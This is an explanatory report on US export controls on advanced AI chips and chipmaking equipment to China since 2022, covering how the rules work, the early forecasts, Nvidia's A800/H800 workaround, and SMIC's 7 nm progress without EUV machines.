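# US chip export restrictions on China since 2022: what they achieved and how expert views of them changed

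## What the restrictions cover and how their effect can be measured

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling China the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips or the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export restrictions, also known as export controls. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular Chinese companies, chiefly the telecoms firm Huawei, but the 2022 rules applied to the whole country. Reuters, in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, called them the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. BIS has revised the rules every year since, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

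### The chip and its supply chain

An AI chip, as sold, is a package with two main parts. A processor does the arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold those numbers and feed them to the processor. Developers use the chips for training, which builds an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. The computing power available for this work is called compute.

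Memory matters because a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years at 16-bit precision, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double.

Production starts with design. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips on general sale, and Google designs its own. Chinese designers include Huawei and Cambricon. Designers use electronic design automation software to turn a circuit of tens of billions of transistors into a blueprint. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), the think tank CSIS named three leading suppliers of this software, all headquartered in the United States, though Germany's Siemens owns one.

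Most chip designers own no factory and send their blueprints to a foundry, which for advanced AI processors is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also make advanced processors, and SMIC is China's leading foundry. A foundry prints circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing methods a process node, with names such as 14 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means denser circuits, which can do more arithmetic with the same area and electricity.

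The maximum density of a chip's circuits depends largely on lithography, the step that prints them. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with light that has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and draw much finer lines in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines and has never sold one to China. A factory that has only DUV machines can approach the same density by splitting a layer's pattern over several exposures, but each exposure takes time and has to line up with the last.

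Extra steps also cause more flaws, which lower the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. In the simplest textbook model, yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The processor in Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a die of about 8 square centimetres. At that size, raising D from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the yield from 45% to 9%. For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the same change cuts it only from 90% to 74%. Real factories do better on large dies than this formula predicts, because makers can switch off a die's broken units and sell it with the rest working. Still, a factory that makes phone chips in quantity can struggle to make AI processors.

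HBM comes from different factories, which stack layers of ordinary working memory and wire them together vertically. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. ChangXin Memory leads China's effort to produce its own, and a shortage of HBM limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. The last step, packaging, joins processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC also does much of this work for AI chips. Packaging can also combine several older, weaker dies into one stronger chip, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) identifies as a possible way around the restrictions.

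All these factories depend on lithography machines and on machines that deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. The dominant suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Their machines contain specialised parts, many of them American, and need the supplier's engineers on site for repairs. CSIS judged this the most durable American advantage. China has its own toolmakers, such as AMEC, but in 2022 they also relied on foreign parts.

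The United States supplies much of the chip design and software and many of the chipmaking machines, but most of the advanced factories are in other countries, as is most production of memory chips and EUV machines. American restrictions can therefore work only if they also apply abroad.

### How a restriction works in law

BIS usually restricts exports by requiring a licence rather than by forbidding sales outright. It defines an item by its technical properties and names the destinations for which exporters must apply. The outcome then depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal but can still approve, while under case-by-case review the outcome is open. CSIS described the 2022 chip rule as a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice. Officials can change how strict a control is by changing the review policy, without repealing the licence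 requirement. In January 2026, BIS did this for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).

The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that no one may supply with goods covered by US rules without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Companies can avoid the list by reorganising. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS began automatically applying the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended this rule for a year, as Swanson (2025) reports in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

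The main instrument for goods made abroad is the foreign direct product rule. It extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or equipment, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. US jurisdiction also covers American goods and foreign goods with more than a small share of American content, usually 25%. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip with American software and sends the design to TSMC, which uses American machines to make it, the chip falls under US rules even if it never enters the United States. TSMC needs a licence to deliver it. A foundry that delivered such chips without a licence would risk losing its supply of American machines, which every advanced factory needs.

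Since November 2023 the chip rules have also depended on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the export of an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably be refused, just as an export to China would be. BIS repeated in May 2026 guidance that the headquarters rule still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. To restrict chipmaking machines, the United States also relies on Japan and the Netherlands, whose rules differ in places from its own.

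### Two units for computing power

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest result. Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. CSET explains that under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The second condition covers small, modern chips that a buyer could use in large numbers.

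Researchers who add up whole stocks of chips prefer a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, or a TPP of roughly 36,000. The two units give the same ratios for most chips, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so dividing TPP by 15,800 gives H100e. The November 2026 rule contains a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power rented to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), which is about 760 H100e.

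Both units are calculated from chip specifications. The H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of HBM to the H100's 80 and runs large models faster. Neither unit accounts for the links between chips, software quality or the hours a chip sits idle, so a total in H100e overstates the useful output of any chip that is weak in those respects.

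The table lists the main changes to the rules.

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines going to China | Congressional Research Service |
| Oct 2023 | New chip thresholds; 43 more countries; Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | CSET |
| Dec 2024 | HBM and more chipmaking machines; 140 additions to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
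| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of AI chips | Congressional Research Service |
| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department drops the AI Diffusion Rule before it takes effect | Reuters |
| Aug 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Congressional Research Service |
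| Sept 2025 | Entity List extended to majority-owned affiliates | Swanson |
| Nov 2025 | Affiliates extension suspended for a year | Swanson |
| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Federal Register |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Crowell & Moring |
| Nov 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for five more countries | Holland & Knight |

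### What "effective" can mean

The official aim of the restrictions, as BIS stated it in 2022, is to limit China's ability to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction (Mondaq, *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022). Much of the debate since then has been about other results: how many advanced chips China makes, how much compute Chinese companies can use, and how good their AI models are. The restrictions could succeed on one of these and fail on another. Their effect on each is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without them, and only what China has can be observed.

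The comparison is difficult to make for chip production. China has subsidised its chip industry under a national plan since 2014, so output would probably have grown in any case, and growth alone doesn't prove that the restrictions failed. The restrictions also have opposing effects on production. Those on machines hold Chinese factories back, while those on finished chips give Chinese designers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. CSIS cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022. Analysts estimating what China would have made without the restrictions therefore have to specify whether they are removing both kinds or just one.

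Compute is a broader quantity, since Chinese companies can also import chips legally, buy smuggled ones or rent capacity abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. Some of that gap would exist without the restrictions if American companies simply spent more. Measuring the restrictions' effect therefore requires an estimate of what Chinese buyers would have ordered without them, given their budgets and Nvidia's limited supply. If a company owns 100,000 H100e and would otherwise have owned 300,000, the effect is 200,000 fewer H100e, even if its stock doubled last year.

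Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent rule changes cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This gap measures how strict the legal limit on a single chip is, but it can't replace an estimate of how many chips reach Chinese data centres.

The restrictions' effect on AI models is harder to measure, because a model's quality depends not only on compute but also on algorithms, data, skilled engineers and whatever its developer can learn from other companies' models. A strong Chinese model might have been stronger with more chips. Scarcity may also have pushed its developers to make efficiency improvements they would otherwise have put off, in which case the restrictions set them back less than the loss of chips alone would have. The effect is also delayed, because companies go on training models for years with chips they stockpiled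 before a rule took effect.

The effect on military use is the hardest to judge, and CSET called it an open question in 2023. Armed forces publish little about their computing. They may need only a small part of a country's compute and can get it before companies do, so a severe shortage among Chinese companies would not show that the military is short too. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but CSIS reports that the university bought them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. That failure was one reason the 2022 restrictions covered the whole country.

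The restrictions' effectiveness is also separate from their salience, meaning how much attention and weight policymakers, analysts and the press give them. News coverage, speeches and bills in Congress are evidence of salience but provide little evidence about chips. In November 2026, a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, brought the rules back into the news and gave several export-control bills new momentum, according to Reuters. The scandal did not change how much compute China had. The restrictions can also have effects that get little attention. A new Chinese phone or AI model makes the news, but a factory producing fewer chips each quarter than it might have done does not.

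## The October 2022 rules and the forecasts of a crippling blow

BIS began introducing the new policy in late August 2022, when it sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD to obtain licences before selling their most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia disclosed its letter on 31 August. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Government Restricts Export of AI Compute GPUs to China and Russia* (2022) listed the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and its successor, the H100, among the affected products. On 7 October BIS published rules that applied to every seller and also covered chip factories and the machines inside them.

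The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The rules covered civilian buyers because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies and the armed forces share technology. BIS argued that this makes it harder for a seller to tell whether a product will end up in a weapon.

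Officials had also begun to describe a much broader aim than keeping chips out of Chinese weapons. The United States had previously tried to stay a few generations of technology ahead of its rivals, but in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Gordon, 2022, *U.S. aims to cripple China's ability to make advanced chips*). Many of the forecasts that followed were about China's technology industry rather than its army.

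### The four chokepoints

Many early commentators referred their readers to a CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official. Allen described four chokepoints, or products for which China depended on American suppliers: AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and parts for those machines.

The rule required a licence for an AI chip only if the chip met two conditions. The first was that its arithmetic power, on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), reached 4,800. Allen gave this threshold as 300 trillion operations per second, which is correct for 16-bit arithmetic; for 8-bit arithmetic it is 600 trillion. The second was that its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's specification for the A100 lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 4,992, and links of 600 gigabytes per second, so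 BIS had set the thresholds just low enough to include it. The condition on links exempted powerful chips for single machines, such as game consoles, but covered those that work together in data centres. Allen expected the administration to leave the thresholds unchanged so that China would fall further behind as chips elsewhere improved.

The second measure was meant to stop Chinese companies from designing replacements. BIS could do little about copies of American design software that Chinese companies already owned or had pirated, but it could use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign foundries from making the most powerful chips those companies designed with it. Allen concluded that the ban on foreign manufacturing covered all chips for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including military universities, supercomputing centres and the surveillance company SenseTime.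 The United States had used the same method against Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, and forced it out of the market for several years.

The third measure was meant to stop Chinese designers shut out of foreign foundries from turning to Chinese ones. BIS restricted exports of certain advanced chipmaking machines to anywhere in China. It also required a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a factory in China that made advanced chips. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* gives the technology levels at which a factory counted as advanced, and notes that each matched a particular Chinese company: SMIC for processors, YMTC for flash storage and ChangXin Memory for working memory.

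| Target | Threshold in October 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 4,800 (trillions of operations per second × bit length) and links of 600 gigabytes per second | BIS |
| Supercomputers | 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet | BIS |
| Factories making processors | 16/14 nm or more advanced | The China Project |
| Factories making flash storage | 128 layers or more | The China Project |
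| Factories making working memory | 18 nm or more advanced | The China Project |

All three companies had already reached these levels, and SMIC had produced some 7 nm chips. The rules therefore threatened production lines already running as well as future ones. Allen thought the United States was trying to push China's manufacturing below the level it had already reached and to shut down SMIC's 14 nm line.

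The fourth measure covered the parts China would need to build its own chipmaking machines. Many are specialised products, such as precision lasers and mirrors, each made by only one company. Allen wrote that without American parts, Chinese toolmakers would have to repeat seven decades of work by the American industry.

From 12 October, BIS also required "US persons" to have a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if every product involved was foreign. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. In response, the American toolmakers immediately withdrew their support staff from nearly all the Chinese factories they served. The Chinese toolmaker Naura and the Dutch company ASML told their American employees to stop work on the affected projects, according to Information Age. One industry executive told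 The China Project that a company like YMTC could run for at most three months without updates from its toolmakers.

BIS was more lenient with foreign-owned factories in China than with Chinese-owned ones. It effectively gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC a one-year reprieve and promised to consider their later license applications case by case.

### What people predicted

The most extreme forecast came from a Twitter thread by @lidangzzz. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated it into English in mid-October, and it spread through reposts such as *Is Biden wrecking the Chinese semi-conductor industry?* @lidangzzz claimed that every American executive and engineer in China's chip factories had resigned overnight. "This is what annihilation looks like," the user wrote, adding that Chinese chipmaking had "no chance of survival". Some people who repeated these lines credited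 them to Schneider, who had only translated them, although he did write of an "industry-wide decapitation" in his own introduction.

The thread's author was wrong that Americans had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. They needed a licence for one kind of work. The China Project called claims of forced mass resignations inaccurate, and thought it too early to judge the full impact. It attributed the panic to the way BIS had specified technology levels but published no list of factories. A single advanced production line could therefore put a whole site off limits, and toolmakers that didn't know which sites were covered pulled out of nearly all of them.

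Allen's best-known phrase, that the United States was "strangling with an intent to kill", describes the policy's aim, but he also forecast its effects. He called the limits on machines a "devastating blow" to Chinese makers of advanced chips, and said their factories might have to slow or halt production. In *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, an article for Time magazine, he described the loss of American machines, spare parts and advice as "a technological death sentence" and wrote that immediate disaster for China was essentially guaranteed.

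Allen's long-term forecast depended on other countries. Toolmakers in Japan and Europe mostly made different machines from the American ones, so they could not replace American suppliers immediately. But China bought $29.6 billion of chipmaking machines in 2021, 29% of the world market, which gave foreign companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. If they did, he warned, the policy could end in disaster for the United States instead.

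In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, expected a "truly devastating" effect for one to three years on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. As stockpiles ran down, Chinese companies would have to use older chips. After four to ten years the effects would still be deep, but China would probably have found other sources of machines and parts. Beyond that, he called the effects "deeply uncertain".

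Sheehan expected China to get relief less from its own inventors than from foreign companies that removed American parts from their products to escape US jurisdiction. Industry insiders already estimated that someone could build a factory free of American restrictions in four to six years. He also cited Washington's earlier restrictions on satellite exports, after which the American share of such exports worldwide fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later.

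People concerned with catastrophic risks from AI also took up the rules within days. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, poppinfresh (2022) was unsure whether the rules would delay Chinese AI by years or decades. The post's questions included whether separating the two economies would make war more likely, by lowering its economic cost, or less likely, because China would overtake the United States later. Another was whether the rules would damage cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

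The replies divided over whether slowing China was worth the loss of influence. One commenter, aogara, expected a delay of a few years and saw a benefit in it, because leading American developers took the dangers of AI more seriously than Chinese ones did. But aogara also thought that the United States would no longer be able to use chip sales to bargain for safety standards, and that war had become more likely. Geoffrey Miller expected the rules to make China invest even more in AI. Wei Dai was impressed by the careful choice of targets, and pointed out that even a Chinese language model trained on Huawei chips had depended on TSMC, which made the chips. This was an early sign that little of China's "domestic" compute was then made in China.

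On LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers, a long comment under *US restricts GPU sales to China* described a possible chain of bankruptcies in which each failed company brought down its suppliers and customers. The commenter feared that China would then have less to lose from a war over Taiwan, and compared embargoes to "one-shot weapons" that work well at first but teach the target to do without the product. About five weeks later, the same commenter reviewed the evidence. The Chinese AI chip designer Biren had cut a third of its staff after TSMC stopped its shipments, Apple had shelved a large order from YMTC, and venture capital had dried up. But the companies still had cash and spare parts, so their survival so far did not show whether a collapse was coming. The Chinese government had not yet announced a rescue. In December, Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing one worth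 $143 billion, and the commenter added this to the review.

### The case against the rules

Nearly all these writers, including those who thought the policy was a mistake, expected serious damage in the first few years. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

The critics argued that a ban would use up American leverage over China and give Chinese chip companies the domestic customers they had lacked. A foundry improves its process by working with demanding designers, and a toolmaker improves its machines by watching them run in a good foundry. Before 2022, as Sheehan explained, China's best companies had little reason to work with one another. Chinese designers sent their chips to TSMC and Chinese foundries bought foreign machines, so weaker Chinese suppliers never got the customers they needed to improve. In the critics' view, selling to China kept it dependent, which gave the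 United States leverage for a real crisis.

For AI chips, the argument was that a ban would help Chinese designers by giving them Nvidia's Chinese revenue. Their chips could not match Nvidia's, so they sold too few to pay for developing better ones. TechSpot's *US-China semiconductor battle* called the ban a major boost for companies like Biren and expected more interest in alternatives to CUDA, the software that ties programmers to Nvidia's chips. If Chinese customers paid for such an alternative, Nvidia might face a new competitor outside China too.

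Allen accepted this reasoning but thought it applied only to the August letters. He argued that a ban on chip sales alone would have given Chinese designers a market, but the October rules prevented them from serving it. The rules kept foreign foundries from making the designers' chips, Chinese foundries from getting the machines to make them, and Chinese toolmakers from getting the parts to build those machines. Sheehan, who had warned against a broad ban, described the policy as a bet that losing parts and foreign engineers would hurt Chinese companies more than working together would help them.

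The reply was strong on the near term but had gaps at the third step. Sheehan noted that the ban on machines covered American products but lacked the chip rule's worldwide reach, so Japanese and Dutch companies could keep selling until their own governments stopped them. Chinese factories had also been buying far more machines than they immediately needed, and Allen admitted that nobody yet knew what they could do with this stockpile. He also pointed out that BIS had not put Cambricon, a leading Chinese AI chip designer, on the Entity List, and had too few staff to enforce its rules. He added that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad could still buy restricted chips and might smuggle them home.

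### The A800 and H800

Nvidia found the first legal workaround. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell China chips with any amount of computing power if their links were slow enough. Within about a month it offered the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later slowed the links on the H100 and sold the result as the H800. Alibaba and Biren slowed the links on their own designs, hoping that TSMC would still make them.

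Slower links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Suppose each step of training takes 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of exchange on A100s. On A800s the exchange would take 30 milliseconds, so the step would take 110 milliseconds instead of 100, cutting training speed by about 9%. Engineers can hide part of this delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek, for example, later trained its best-known models on H800s.

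Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS stopped the sales, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies on Epoch AI's data. Together these equal about 155,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates, with less certainty, that all the A100s China bought in the two years before the rules equal about 62,000. China therefore legally bought roughly two and a half times as much compute in the first year of the restrictions as it had in A100s over the previous two years. Most of the increase came from the faster H100 generation, which the rule was meant to keep out.

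These sales contradict the forecasts about access to chips, at least for the first year. Without the restrictions Chinese companies might have bought more chips and would certainly have had faster links, but they did not have to fall back on older technology. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* (2023) cited the sales as one sign that BIS had set its limits too loosely to hold China back. The sales are weak evidence about the limits on machines and parts, because TSMC made the chips in Taiwan. They also delayed any test of the critics' argument, because companies that could still buy from Nvidia had less reason to switch to Chinese suppliers.

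The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November and rewrote the definition of a restricted chip. The main change, as the National Law Review noted, was to drop the condition on links. The TPP threshold stayed at 4,800, but every chip that reached it now needed a licence. That included the A800, which scores 4,992, the same as the A100, and the H800, which scores about 15,800. BIS also added the performance-density test for smaller chips.

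The headquarters rule, which BIS introduced at the same time, dealt with the foreign subsidiaries that Allen had worried about, but it didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

One public comment on the 2022 rules asked BIS to give companies more time to prepare before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts. The condition on links had already given those buyers a year to stockpile AI chips. BIS left another opening because the new thresholds measured arithmetic but not memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* points out that neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, combined much weaker arithmetic with very fast memory.

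## Huawei's 2023 phone and China's chipmaking without the best machines

On 29 August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G, which American restrictions had kept out of its recent phones. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, measured the smallest features of the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000s. They were smaller than SMIC's 14 nm process could print but larger than those of 5 nm chips. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the processor with a 7 nm process it calls N+2.

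The rule that put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 had set a limit of 10 nm, and BIS later set one of 16/14 nm for Chinese processor factories. SMIC had now passed both limits with a chip in a phone that Huawei was selling by the million. Huawei had been the best-known case of restrictions that worked. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, it sold 240 million phones in 2019 but at the start of 2023 hoped to sell only 30 million. After the launch, analysts close to its suppliers reported a target of 60 million for 2024.

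Chinese state media declared the sanctions a failure, and SemiAnalysis called the existing limits on lithography machines "flimsy". Raimondo, however, told CBS News that Huawei's chip was years behind American ones, which showed that the restrictions were working (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*).

The timing weakens both conclusions. SMIC was selling simpler 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022, and it had been developing N+2 since early 2020. CSIS thought SMIC had lacked practice with its machines rather than the machines themselves. The phone therefore proved that BIS had failed to push SMIC back below 14 nm, but it was much weaker evidence of how SMIC would fare once it needed new machines.

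### How DUV machines print such fine lines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers measure how fine the pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The finest pitch a DUV machine can comfortably print in one exposure is about 80 nanometres, but the densest layers of a 7 nm chip need half that or less.

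Factories get there by using each printed line as a mould:

1. The machine prints temporary lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. Another machine coats them with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from all flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each line.
4. The factory dissolves the original lines. Each has left two thin walls, so the pitch is now 40 nanometres.

This is double patterning. Repeating steps 2 to 4, with the walls as the new moulds, gives quadruple patterning. A SemiAnalysis laboratory cut open a later SMIC chip and found transistor parts about 32 nanometres apart, which SMIC had probably made from a printed pitch of 128 nanometres (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

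The method produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them where the circuit has gaps, and each cut must be within a few nanometres of its target. TSMC accepted slower production and lower yield when it began making 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018. It then switched some of the work to EUV, while SMIC had to continue without it.

Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that about half of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. With CSIS's figures of $10,000 and 550 phone chips per wafer, a working chip costs about $24 at TSMC's yield and $36 at SMIC's, not counting SMIC's additional steps. A press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki predicted a yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process and prices 50% above TSMC's, but this is weak evidence.

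A phone maker can tolerate a yield of 50%, especially with state support. The same factory would have a far lower yield on AI chips because they are larger. In the textbook formula, a 50% yield on the Kirin's 107-square-millimetre die implies about 0.65 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only about one in 200 dies the size of Nvidia's H100 would be flawless, though many of the others would be usable with their broken units switched off.

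### Where SMIC got its machines

SMIC bought much of its equipment legally. Under the 2020 listing, officials were to refuse licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Very few machines fit that description, because a factory can reuse as much as 90% of its 14 nm equipment for the next nodes. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for suppliers to SMIC. It began refusing nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. American companies could also ship many machines from factories in Singapore and Malaysia without applying for a licence.

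EUV machines were the main exception. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from delivering one to SMIC. ASML had been ready to ship, and SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European research laboratories.

The October 2022 rules cut advanced Chinese plants off from American machines, parts and engineers, but Japan's restrictions took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. The Dutch also let ASML complete licensed deliveries until the end of the year. Chinese imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. South Korean companies also sold parts and trained Chinese staff.

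Another gap was that, for most machines, the American rules depended on what the receiving plant made. Suppliers could not sell these machines to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's advanced plants in Shanghai, but they could sell the same machines to an SMIC plant making 28 nm chips if they had no reason to think they would go elsewhere. SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was ordering machines for 28 nm lines and using them for 7 nm. Other industry sources told CSIS that only parts, not whole machines, were being diverted, and that this happened through third parties. CSIS found no proof either way.

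Toolmakers' accounts show that China kept buying large amounts of equipment. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen, who had described the four chokepoints in 2022, compared the six largest toolmakers' revenue in China with their revenue elsewhere. For the three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, revenue in China grew faster than revenue elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. A growing share of it came from machines shipped from outside the United States. The three companies' sales in China were 1.1 times all American exports of such machines to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, which suggests that by then about two-thirds of the machines were shipped from other countries.

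Allen attributed the growth to stockpiling. BIS had promised to update its rules every year, so Chinese factories bought ahead of each update. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, said that their Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought, which implies that many machines had not yet been installed.

In December 2024 BIS extended its rules to more kinds of machine, too late to stop those already in Chinese warehouses. US rules also remained stricter than those of its allies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still maintain machines in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors could not. Allen concluded at about that time that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy, since they push production offshore and encourage substitutes,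 but few of its benefits.

### What SMIC can make in 2026

Huawei used SMIC's N+2 process for three generations of phone processors. The next processor, the Kirin 9030, uses a newer SMIC process called N+3. Based on the dimensions Ahmad and Wagner measured, N+3 fits about 22% more transistors than N+2 into the same area.

| Process | Million transistors per square millimetre | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
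| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Older process, uses EUV | Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | SMIC's densest in mass production | Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | Projection; about equal to TSMC N5 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia's Rubin chips | Epoch AI |

SMIC has achieved a transistor density that many people in 2022 thought impossible, but the chip's efficiency is much less impressive. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design, but Ahmad and Wagner also blame the older process. They think SMIC can reach N+4 with DUV machines, though this would require quadruple patterning on more layers and leave less room for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade, with TSMC's chips about twice as dense throughout.

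So did the restrictions fail? Measured against the limit BIS drew, yes, since SMIC is now well beyond it.

The case for success depends on where SMIC would otherwise be, and Huawei's phones offer a rough comparison. TSMC made a 7 nm processor for Huawei in 2018 and a 5 nm one in 2020. SMIC matched the 2018 chip's process five years later, but by late 2026 it was still not mass-producing chips on a process as dense as the 2020 chip's. Its lag behind TSMC has therefore grown from five years to at least six. The main reason is that China has been denied EUV machines since 2019, so people who cite SMIC's position as a success of the October 2022 rules are partly crediting them with the effect of an earlier decision.

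High costs are also weaker evidence of the restrictions' success than they seem. CSIS calculated in 2023 that 35,000 wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year at TSMC's 7 nm price. China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on its chip industry since 2014, so it can afford to pay well above the market price for chips it considers strategic.

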